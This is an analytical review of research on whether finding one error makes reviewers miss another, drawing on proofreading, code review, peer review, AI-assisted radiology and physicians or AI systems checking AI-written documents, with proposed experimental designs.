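Unlike someone looking for faces in a forest, a report reviewer reads for an hour or more, mostly in order, and has to follow what the text means. Researchers have studied people looking for errors in text to proofread, program code and scientific papers. Only the proofreading researchers set out to test for subsequent search misses. The others planted several errors for different reasons, and their results are easy to misread as evidence about whether finding one error affects finding the next.

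### Typos in lists of words

Eliza Barach, Leah Gloskey and Heather Sheridan of the University at Albany published the most direct test of this question in 2021. They tracked the eye movements of people looking for typos in lists of words, which were either in a straight line or scattered across the screen. Finding one typo made people less likely to find a second.

A conference summary from the same project, *Eye Movements Reveal Satisfaction of Search Effects in Proofreading* (2019), gives "carpeb" for "carpet" as an example of an easy typo. A hard one was "mitsake" for "mistake", which keeps all the right letters and almost the right shape. People who found the easy typo were more likely to miss the hard one. The summary also mentions an experiment with paragraphs, but it reports a single result for both experiments, and the 2021 paper is about the word lists.

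In an undergraduate thesis, *Visual Search Array Structure and Satisfaction of Search Errors*, Gloskey (2018) found that layout made no difference to subsequent search misses. A line of words, unlike a forest scene, has an obvious order and end, which might keep people from stopping too soon, but this was apparently not enough to prevent the misses.

After finding the easy typo, people finished the list sooner, spent less time looking at the hard typo and went back to it less often. The researchers took this as evidence for early termination and against resource depletion, and the faster finish agrees with what Hollingworth and colleagues later found in the forest. The shorter looks are weaker evidence. People tend to linger on a word once they notice something wrong with it, so missing the typo in "mitsake" could have caused the brief look, rather than the other way round.

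The scoring may also have exaggerated the effect. Gloskey's result is based on trials in which participants detected the easy typo first, and Becker and colleagues showed that selecting trials this way can produce an apparent effect when there is none. The risk is probably greater with words than with letters. People can notice a dark T without looking directly at it, but they usually have to look directly at "carpeb" to see that it is wrong, so the order of finds may depend mostly on which typo they come to first. Suppose people find a hard typo 80% of the time when it is alone, and find it before the easy one on half of the lists where they find both. The usual calculation would then give a detection rate of 67% for the hard typo even if the easy one had no influence. A drop of 13 percentage points would therefore not be evidence of an effect, although a much larger drop would be.

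Even a large effect in word lists might not apply to the unit error. *One page of text*, a study of eye movements in different kinds of reading, treats spell checking as closer to a search task than to ordinary reading. Someone checking a list can judge each word on its own. The "mg" on page 21 is a valid unit, so a reviewer can tell that it is wrong there only if she knows the drug or compares the dose with its source.

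### Typos in continuous text

An older experiment used real prose and many more typos. In *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, Ahr (1959) had 216 students proofread 15 pages of a book chapter on the geography of Canada. Each typo was a missing letter, a wrong letter or two swapped letters. Ahr randomly divided the students into six groups, whose copies had between 6 and 120 typos per five pages.

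| Typos per five pages | Share found in the first ten pages |
|---|---|
| 6 | 71% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 15 | 78% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 60 | 85% |
| 120 | 79% |

Students given more typos mostly found a larger share of them, whereas we might expect a smaller share if every find made the next one less likely. They don't seem to have marked words more freely, since the number of correct words they marked did not rise steadily with the number of typos. Ahr's explanation was that proofreaders who meet few errors come to expect few, and so become less ready to see one.

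The share of typos that students found fell again at the highest density, 24 per page. At that density the next typo is often only a line or two away, so a brief lapse of attention after each find could have made students miss more. They may also have run short of time, because they had to finish within a class period.

These comparisons mix the effect of finding errors with the effect of expecting them. The last five pages of Ahr's experiment are more relevant to the question about the AI-written report. Ahr split each group into three subgroups, which got 6, 30 or 120 typos in those pages, regardless of how many they had seen before. This allows a comparison of students who faced the same number of typos but had found very different numbers earlier.

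Students whose earlier pages had 30 or more typos per five pages found 79% of the typos in the last section, compared with 74% for the others. Ahr concluded that earlier density had no effect, but the difference across the six groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p was about .06). In the copies with just six typos in the last section, students who had seen many typos earlier found 81% and the others found 70%, though this is weaker evidence because the comparison was picked out after the fact. This was the only one of these experiments that followed readers across many pages, and finding many typos early on did no visible harm to later detection and may have helped it.

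This doesn't show that finding a wrong date on page 3 would help a reviewer find the unit error. Ahr's typos were all of similar kinds, so a student who had found fifty had learned what to look for. Every student had also come across at least 12 typos before the last section, so the experiment compares a few earlier errors with many. The question about the report is how finding one error, rather than none, affects the search for the next.

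Ahr's typos were also fairly easy to find. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people checking connected passages for errors of spelling, grammar and meaning missed 39% of them. When the errors were marked, people failed to correct only 7%. So most of the difficulty was in noticing that something was wrong, which is also the reviewer's difficulty with the unit error.

### Two bugs in one code change

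Programmers routinely check each other's changes before adding them to a shared program. This practice, called code review, resembles checking a report more than proofreading does, because the reviewer has to understand what the code is meant to do and the material is often spread over several files.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers pay less attention to later files. They recruited 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, which the reviewers were not told about. The researchers chose at random which bug came first.

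One bug was a missing "break", a command that stops a program from running on into the next case. Without it, the program charged customers in the UK too much for shipping. The other was an unhandled corner case, an unusual input that the programmer had overlooked. According to the notes above the code, customers at membership level 2 should get a 10% discount, but the code gave them none. An experienced programmer can recognize a missing "break" by its pattern, much as a reader recognizes a typo. The corner case is more like the unit error, because a reviewer has to compare the code with the notes to find it. One participant who missed it explained that "there was not anything obviously wrong with the code".

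Of the 106 reviewers, 30 found neither bug, 50 found one and 26 found both. They found the corner case 61% of the time when it was in the first file and 36% when it was in the last (p = .011). They found the missing "break" 52% of the time when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a smaller drop that could easily have been due to chance.

The experiment can't show whether the drop for the corner case was a subsequent search miss. Reviewers who reached it in the last file had already passed another bug, but they may also have been more tired or more eager to finish. The first file was on reviewers' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. No group had a bug only in the last file, so we don't know how often reviewers would have found it there if the first file had been clean.

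The published counts allow a partial check. If finding the missing "break" made reviewers overlook the corner case in the last file, the drop in detection should appear mainly among those who had found the missing "break".

| | Found the corner case when it was in the first file | Found it when it was in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the missing "break" | 15 of 24 (63%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
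| Reviewers who did not | 19 of 32 (59%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |

The drop was about 20 percentage points among reviewers who found the missing "break" and 30 points among those who did not. Finding the first bug therefore cannot be the main reason for the drop. The groups are small and were not formed at random, so the difference between 20 and 30 points means little.

Fregnan and colleagues concluded that finding one bug had not affected finding the other, citing a test with a p-value of .888. That value matches a test of a different question, whether the two file orders differed in the share of successful reviewers who found both bugs (15 of 43 in one order and 11 of 33 in the other). It does not match a comparison of reviewers who did and did not find a given bug.

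However, the direct comparison gives a similar result. Reviewers who found the corner case found the missing "break" 50% of the time, and the others found it 44% of the time (p is about .57). If finding one bug were unrelated to finding the other, about 25 reviewers should have found both, and 26 did. But these figures combine careful and careless reviewers, which can hide a real tendency to miss one bug after finding another.

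The same paper also includes evidence from real code reviews of 219,476 proposed changes to 138 popular Java programs. Later files received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the change and several other factors. But reviewers may have good reasons to comment less on later files. In 8 of 100 reviews the researchers checked by hand, someone had left a single comment asking for the same correction everywhere, so the later cases would look overlooked in a count of comments.

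When the researchers revealed the bugs and asked participants about them, 73% said the corner case's position had not influenced whether they found it. If people are equally unaware of how a first find affects them, we will not learn much by asking a reviewer whether the wrong date distracted her.

### When another reviewer has pointed out a bug

Code reviewers can often see each other's comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked whether a comment about one bug makes the next reviewer overlook others. Their experiment had 85 developers and two pieces of code, each with two bugs of one type and one of another. The researchers randomly showed some developers a comment pointing out one of the two matching bugs, and showed the rest no comment. They then counted who found the two remaining bugs.

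The comment on the first piece of code was about a null value, which makes a program crash when it tries to use the missing data. The comment on the second was about a corner case that gave a wrong result.

| Comment was about | Bug to be found | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A null value | Another null value | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| A null value | A wrong result | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
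| A corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| A corner case | A null value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The first row shows a large benefit. Developers rarely check for the kind of null value in the first piece of code because they assume another part of the program has done so, and the comment reminded them to look. The comment about a corner case had no clear effect, probably because developers look for corner cases anyway. By analogy, a wrong unit on page 3 might help the reviewer of the AI-written report by reminding her to check the units on page 21.

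For bugs of a different type, developers in both the second and fourth rows found the bug less often with a comment, but neither difference is statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments do not stop reviewers from finding other types of bug, and that a larger experiment would probably show only a trivial effect. The data don't support that much confidence. Across the two rows, developers found the different bug 63% of the time with a comment and 71% without one. The true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 11. The ten-point loss seen in the forest experiment is well within that range.

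Reading a comment about a bug is also different from finding one, because a developer who finds a bug herself has spent time and effort on it and may feel that she has done her job. The developers who saw no comment could still find the commented bug on their own, and some did. The experiment therefore compares being told about a bug with having the chance to discover it.

Spadini and colleagues also tested whether developers who had found one bug were less likely to find another. They saw no significant difference, but this test also pools careful and careless developers.

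### Planted errors in scientific papers

Journals send papers to outside experts, who advise the editor on whether to publish them. To test this process, researchers have planted errors in papers and counted how many the experts reported. Among studies of written material, these are the most similar to reviewing a long report, because the errors concern methods and conclusions and the reviewers are experts.

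Reviewers miss most of the planted errors. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer reported more than five. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that in another 1998 experiment, by Baxt and colleagues, 68% of reviewers did not realize that the results of an invented paper failed to support its conclusions.

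The largest of these studies, by Schroter and colleagues in 2008, used reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* puts the number of reviewers at 607. They received three previously published trials to which the researchers had added nine major errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, there were also five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. Reviewers reported an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%. This rate is a useful benchmark for the unit error and is somewhat worse than the 40% assumed in the earlier example.

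None of this shows that finding one error made reviewers miss the rest, which may have been hard to find anyway. Everyone who reviewed a given paper received the same set of errors, so no copy contained, say, a faulty statistical test without a faulty randomization procedure.

Reviewers may also have noticed errors that they did not report, because the editor mainly needs a verdict. An expert who recommends rejection because a trial wasn't properly randomized has little reason to list a mislabeled table as well, but she would then score only one out of nine in the experiment.

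Errors that reviewers notice but don't report could change the results a great deal. Suppose 100 reviewers each notice five major errors. Forty list all five, and the other sixty decide to reject the paper and list only the two worst. The average reported is then (40 × 5 + 60 × 2) ÷ 100, or 3.2, which is close to what Schroter's reviewers reported. The actual number of unreported errors is unknown and may be much smaller than in this example. But an experimenter who wants to measure what reviewers notice has to ask them for a complete list, and preferably ask again after they have given their verdict.

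Another difficulty is that some reviewers reported many errors and others very few. For the paper on which reviewers reported 2.58 major errors on average, the standard deviation was 1.9. It would be no more than about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same chance of reporting each error, and reporting one had no bearing on the others. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes that in studies of this kind, some reviewers found no errors at all. With reviewers this uneven, pooled results would be a poor guide to how finding one error affects finding the next.

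### Isolating the effect of a find

The typo studies come closest to isolating the effect of finding an error, but their result depends on how the lists were scored. The last five pages of Ahr's experiment used random assignment and continuous text, but every group had earlier errors in its text. Spadini and colleagues randomly assigned people to see a comment, so their result is about being told of an error rather than finding one. Neither the file-order experiment nor the peer-review studies can separate the effect of finding one error from the difficulty or position of the next.

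The file-order experiment would be easy to adapt. The corner case would stay in the last file for everyone, and half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would get a first file with the missing "break" corrected. Position and fatigue would then be much the same for both groups. In the original experiment, reviewers found the corner case 36% of the time when it was in the last file. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of ten percentage points from that rate, the researchers would need about 330 reviewers in each group. The original experiment had 106 in total.

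Finding that many developers would be hard, but the *BMJ* has already recruited enough reviewers. Researchers repeating the *BMJ* study could give half the reviewers a version of the paper with its most obvious major error corrected, and ask all of them to list every flaw whatever their verdict. If reviewers report a particular serious error about 29% of the time, detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 280 people in each group, and the original study had 607 in total.

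## When a machine has already marked something

Software often checks a document or an image before a person does. Suppose it has already highlighted the wrong date when the reviewer opens the report. She no longer has to find that error, but the highlight could still affect whether she catches the unit error on page 21, in any of three ways:

- Dealing with the highlight takes effort. She checks and corrects the date, which leaves less time or attention for the rest.
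- The highlight draws her eye. She jumps from one highlight to the next and skims the text in between.
- She takes the lack of a highlight on page 21 as a sign that the page is fine.

The first two resemble a subsequent search miss, because something on page 3 causes the miss on page 21. The third can happen even in a report with no highlights. It is a form of what researchers call automation bias, which means trusting a machine too much.

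### Computer-aided detection on chest images

Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious spots on a medical image for a radiologist to check. If finding a nodule uses up attention, software that finds it should leave the radiologist more attention for other abnormalities. *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 16 readers and 57 chest X-rays, about half of which showed a real abnormality. Each reader saw every X-ray twice, once with an added nodule and once without.

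The software was simulated, and it put a dot on every added nodule and nowhere else. Readers had to accept or reject the dot before describing anything else. They clearly used the dots, because they reported more nodules than readers in an earlier experiment without dots (49 against 43). But they were still worse at detecting the real abnormalities when a nodule was present. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.68 to 0.65 (one-sided P < .05), and the size of the effect did not differ significantly from the earlier result (P = .52).

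So a marked nodule seems to do about as much harm as one that readers find themselves. The evidence is fairly weak, since the comparison was between separate experiments and could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The third effect is an unlikely explanation because the software only marked nodules, so readers could infer nothing about a broken rib from the lack of a dot on it.

Readers also seemed to need stronger evidence than in the earlier experiments before reporting a real abnormality (P = .052). Berbaum and colleagues suggest that the readers may have searched less. But Berbaum and Krupinski later found a similar reluctance in readers who spent just as long on each image, so reluctance alone doesn't show that the search was shorter.

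Adamo and colleagues cite the chest CT experiment by Schartz and colleagues as a possible exception. In one session, simulated software marked the nodules, and readers detected them much more accurately and sooner than without the marks. But the two experiments don't really conflict, because the software marked the distracting abnormality in 2007 and the one readers tended to miss in the CT experiment. Readers of the CT scans had also shown no subsequent search miss effect without the marks, so there was none for the marks to remove.

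When the nodules in the CT scans were marked, readers still detected the other, unmarked abnormalities as accurately as before. This is the more useful result for document review. However, the readers had already seen the same scans without marks, and this familiarity could have hidden a small drop in accuracy.

### When part of the image stands out

Contrast material makes the bowel stand out whether or not anything is wrong there, so the misses it causes elsewhere in the image are a fairly direct test of whether a highlight draws the eye away. According to Adamo and colleagues, Franken and colleagues guessed after a 1994 experiment on these misses that the bright areas had attracted attention, leaving the darker ones unexplored.

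In 1996, Berbaum and colleagues tested this guess by tracking the eyes of ten radiologists. The researchers chose the patients whose contrast images had caused the largest drop in detection in a previous experiment. On the contrast images, radiologists spent significantly less time looking at the regions without contrast than they did at the same regions on plain X-rays. Their misses were mostly recognition and decision errors on plain X-rays, but mostly scanning errors on contrast images. Because the researchers selected the worst cases, the experiment shows how contrast can cause misses but not how often it does.

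An added nodule did not have this effect on chest X-rays. Readers who missed the real abnormality had usually looked at it. A yellow highlight is probably more like the contrast material than the nodule, because it stands out before the reviewer starts reading. If so, she might never properly read the sentence with the wrong unit.

### Eye movements with AI support

Modern AI systems mark suspicious areas of a mammogram and give each one a score. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without such a system. Half of the women had breast cancer. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the radiologists detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they cleared.

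| | Without AI | With AI | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < .001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | .06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | .46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | .33 |
| Share of the breast that readers looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | .004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | .006 |

With AI, radiologists looked at about one-seventh less of the breast and spent an extra second on the lesion. They seem to have spent about as long on everything else, since subtracting the time on the lesion from the total leaves about 25 seconds with or without AI. This calculation is rough because only the women with cancer had a lesion to look at. The narrower search therefore fits better with the idea that marks draw the eye than with the idea that they use up time.

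Readers had to click a button to see the AI's marks. According to Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025), Gommers and colleagues think that readers began with their usual search and turned to the marked areas only after clicking. This would explain why readers reached the lesion no sooner with AI (3.8 seconds) than without it (3.4 seconds).

A narrower search is not necessarily worse. Without AI, radiologists looked directly at only 11% of the breast but detected 82% of the cancers, so they evidently chose well where to look. The extra area they covered without AI may have contained very little of interest. The overall results can't show whether the narrower search did harm, because they combine cancers that the AI marked with any that it missed, and a narrower search would mainly harm detection of the unmarked ones.

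Marks don't always narrow the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that readers reached the lesion sooner and looked at it for longer when marks were shown. But they also took longer overall and covered more of the lungs. Perhaps a mark narrows the search mostly when readers keep to their usual time, as reviewers with a queue of reports are likely to do.

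### Cancers that the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) scored those unmarked cancers separately. Ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Median sensitivity for these was 71% without AI and 39% with it (p < .01), so a typical reader found ten of the 14 alone but only five or six with AI.

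This loss is much larger than in any of the nodule experiments, but it may have little to do with subsequent search misses. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes the danger as a "clean" AI result, which would be the third effect. Hall also quotes Taib's explanation that the AI "failed to highlight the correct area", but that would also describe a mammogram with a mark in the wrong place, which could have drawn the reader's eye away from the cancer. Scoring mammograms with no marks separately from those with a misplaced mark would help to distinguish the two effects, though with only 14 cancers the comparison would be uncertain.

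The eye movements suggest that looking around less was not the main problem. On these cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of about 6%, whereas the share of cancers they found fell by 45%. Many readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. The fixation rate does not show whether they looked at the cancer itself, so this explanation is an inference.

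Readers sometimes rejected the AI's marks. The test also included 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, and readers correctly cleared 39% of them with AI, compared with 21% without. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, in which the AI made two marks scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them despite the marks.

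Readers therefore reported less in both groups of mammograms, which resembles the Type II effect in the chest studies. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar pattern. AI support reduced sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%, and it also cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. Gommers's readers did not become more reluctant to report findings, so the pattern may depend on the AI system or on how often it is wrong.

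In Taib's test, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than a useful product would be. The 32-point loss applies only to cancers that the AI missed, so the total harm in a clinic would depend on how many it missed there. But readers who rarely see the AI make a mistake might trust it more. Everyone read without AI first, so something besides the AI could have changed between the two rounds. But according to Taib, eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong, which would be odd if readers had just become tired of the test.

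Readers also spent longer on heavily marked mammograms. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The heavily marked images may have been harder to read. If the marks caused the delay, readers dealt with them by taking more time, but this was a study in which nobody was waiting for the next patient's result.

### When it is reasonable to trust an unmarked page

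Radiologists in Germany's national screening programme also seem to read faster when AI finds nothing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* gives a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those it had left unclassified. The tagged examinations were probably easier, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI, so we don't know how much of the difference the tag caused.

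Hurrying through the tagged examinations may have been sensible. The researchers calculated that the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody had read them at all. A clean result from a good system is evidence, and a radiologist who ignored it would waste time on healthy women.

It is hard to tell how much people trust a machine's clean results from how often they agree with them. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 389 radiologists reading 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one.

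High agreement with the AI's negative results does not by itself show that the radiologists accepted them too readily, because radiologists who ignored the AI would also agree with most of them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show a clot, and that the AI detects 88% of clots and correctly clears 86% of the other scans, which are typical figures for such systems. It would find no clot in 786 scans and be right about 774 of them. A perfect radiologist who never looked at the AI's results would therefore agree with 98.5% of its negative results.

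Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the radiologists could have been learning to tell when the AI was right, or just deferring to it more.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows that radiologists can defer heavily to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Correct suggestions probably raised accuracy, so these gaps overstate the harm wrong suggestions did compared with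 no suggestion. The experiment also tested wrong ratings of whole images, not a machine's failure to mark one part of an image.

### Highlights in a long report

These experiments all used images. In a document, it matters even more what the software has checked. A spell-checker underlines "carpeb" but not the "mg" on page 21, because "mg" is spelled correctly. It doesn't check doses, so a reviewer who takes the missing underline as a sign that the dose is right has misunderstood the tool.

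An AI critique, an AI-written list of problems in a document, is harder to interpret. It may cover facts, calculations and reasoning, so if it mentions no problem on page 21, that is some evidence that the page is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to defer to AI, but the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly. A well-written paragraph about the wrong date could make a reviewer think the AI had checked the dose just as carefully.

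How much reassurance a reviewer should take depends on how many serious flaws the AI misses, and also on what else it has marked. In the earlier example, 30% of reports had a serious flaw, and obvious flaws were more common in those reports. Suppose the AI marks every obvious flaw and 80% of serious ones, and never marks anything that is correct. Out of 1,000 reports:

- 176 have a mark on an obvious flaw only, and 36 of these (20%) contain a serious flaw that the AI missed
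- 584 have no marks, and 24 of these (4%) contain a serious flaw that the AI missed

Lijo's break-even rate for a full check was 4.5%. By that standard, the reviewer could reasonably approve a report with no marks, but she should fully check one where the AI has marked only a wrong date. In practice she might do the reverse, because correcting the date feels like fixing the report's problem.

A comment pointing out an error may have the same effect whether it comes from software or a colleague. In the code review experiment, another reviewer's comment about one bug had no clear effect on whether developers found a different kind of bug. The experiment did not test what people conclude when there is no comment.

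Researchers could separate the effects in documents by giving reviewers different versions of the AI-written report, all with the unit error on page 21 left unmarked. The table shows which detection rates to compare.

| First version | Second version | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct date, no software | Correct date, software that highlights nothing | The effect of reading no mark as a clean result |
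| Correct date, no software | Wrong date, no software | The effect of an obvious flaw that reviewers have to find themselves |
| Correct date, software that highlights nothing | Wrong date, highlighted by the software | The effect of an obvious flaw that the software has marked |

If the last two differences were about equal, a mark would affect reviewers much as finding an error themselves does. The 2007 chest experiment measured the second of these differences and relied on earlier experiments for the first. If 40% of reviewers normally catch the unit error, a study would need about 350 reviewers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point loss. Comparing the two differences precisely would take more. Showing that a mark causes only a five-point loss when a reviewer's own find causes ten would require about 2,900 reviewers per version.

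It would be easier to test whether the mark uses up reviewers' effort or draws their attention. Every reviewer would get the version with the highlighted date. Half of them, chosen at random, would only click to accept the correction, while the rest would look up the right date and write it in. If effort is the problem, the reviewers who look up the date should miss the unit error more often. If the highlight mainly draws attention, the two groups should miss the unit error about equally often, and both should spend little time on page 21.

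## Review of AI-written documents, and labels that stop at the first error

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an obvious error in an AI-written document changes how often reviewers catch a serious one. The nearest evidence comes from physicians who checked AI drafts with planted errors, and from AI systems that reviewed papers with several errors each.

### People checking AI drafts

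In an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages, starting from AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of these on average. For each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error, and only one physician corrected all four.

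These figures count flawed drafts rather than individual errors, and it's unclear from the published summaries whether any draft contained two errors. Even if one did, a single score for the whole draft would not show whether finding one error affected the reviewer's chance of finding the other.

Some physicians changed a flawed draft without fixing the error. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. They missed the error in about 67%, so roughly a quarter of the flawed drafts went out after a physician had changed something but left the error in. The change may have been a friendlier greeting or a failed attempt to fix the error, and the same physicians might have missed the error even if they had changed nothing else.

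This experiment would be easy to adapt. Two of the four flawed drafts, chosen at random for each physician, would also contain an obvious slip, such as the wrong patient name. If physicians normally catch a third of the serious errors, a study with about 160 physicians would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point drop in that rate. But a short reply leaves less room for early stopping than a 30-page report, so a null result would not settle the question for long documents.

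An obvious error could also help a reviewer catch the next one. Nine in ten of the physicians in Biro's study agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and three in four that they were safe to use. A reply addressed to the wrong patient might have shaken that trust and made them check the rest. We can't learn much about this from radiology experiments, because finding a nodule gives a radiologist no reason to distrust the rest of the X-ray.

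Human review sometimes works much better than it did for Biro's physicians. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human reviewers cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to catch than a wrong dose because they often make no sense in context.

The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, since the reader has to notice something that isn't there, but the evidence is mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements.

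Lawyers face the same problem under formal rules. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone filing AI-assisted documents to "carefully review" them. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that the value of such a review depends on how often the AI tools fail, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. Existing studies of legal AI measure only how often the tools fail, so they can't show whether a lawyer who has just deleted an invented citation is more or less likely to notice that the draft misstates a real case.

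### AI systems as reviewers

A reviewer rarely gets a document with exactly one error. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI checker run on 2,500 published papers about AI found an average of 4.66 objective mistakes per paper. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on where they were published, had a mistake that might affect the results or how readers understood them.

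Human experts confirmed 83.2% of a sample of the flagged mistakes, and the checker caught 60% of the errors that researchers had planted. If real mistakes are as hard to catch as the planted ones, the true average is about 6.5 per paper (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60). Most papers with a serious mistake would then contain minor ones too. If finding a minor mistake does make reviewers miss a serious one, that could happen in most of these papers.

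Several groups have tested AI reviewers by planting errors, as the *BMJ* researchers did with human reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

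Every paper had ten planted errors, so the results can't show whether a system would have caught a missed error if it had been the only one planted. Any interference was only partial, because some system caught 93 of the errors despite the other nine in the same paper.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, came closer to testing for interference. They made three flawed copies of each of 30 papers. Most copies contained four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant, and the combinations varied at random, so the researchers could test whether AI reviewers missed more errors when another error in the same copy was blatant.

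The reviewers caught 47% of errors when the worst other error was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. Zubeldia and colleagues found no measurable effect. But the 95% interval for the change from clear to blatant runs from a loss of 11.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a loss as large as the one in the forest experiment is possible.

The comparison also lacks the most useful case, an error with no others around it. The nearest substitute is an error with three subtle neighbors, which only about one error in 27 would have had. "Subtle" also did not always mean hard to notice. The subtle general errors were typos and repeated words, and in the machine-learning papers the AI reviewers caught 71% of these but only 45% of the clear ones. A copy with only subtle neighbors could therefore still contain an obvious flaw, which the comparison is supposed to exclude.

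In a separate analysis, Zubeldia and colleagues report that finding one error in a paper did not strongly predict finding another. They counted how many of each paper's errors a system caught, and the counts varied about as much as they would if the finds were independent. But each count combined three copies of the paper that the system had reviewed separately. Only 18 of the 66 possible pairs among a paper's 12 errors were in the same copy, so this analysis could easily have missed one find interfering with another.

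A limit on the length of a review can hide a serious error more directly. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, while the human reviewers averaged 8.8. The scientists found that the AI reviewers tended to exaggerate minor issues. With only five criticisms allowed, a minor issue can take the place of a serious one that the reviewer also noticed.

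Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for a single error in one note of each pair. They tested whether AI judges gave the flawed note the lower score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges' performance was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Adding the same obvious error to both notes in every pair would provide the missing comparison, at least for AI judges, by showing whether they are worse at detecting the original error when another is present.

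### Why some labels stop at the first error

Some reviewers of AI-written text have instructions to stop at the first error. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained an AI model to judge step-by-step solutions to math problems. Such a model is called a reward model because developers can use its scores as a reward when they train another model. People labeled the steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for about 95% of the data the task ended at the first negative step (first-error labeling).

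Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first error for two reasons. They wanted to compare step-by-step labels with a simpler method that trains the model only on whether the whole solution is right. Stopping at the first error kept the comparison simple, because the step labels then added just one fact about a wrong solution, the location of its first mistake. It also limited the work of labeling, because without an answer key, a person already has to look for a mistake to decide whether a solution is right.

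Labeling only up to the first error loses no information if we just need to know whether a solution is correct. The reward model scores a solution by the probability that every step is correct, and a single wrong step makes the solution wrong.

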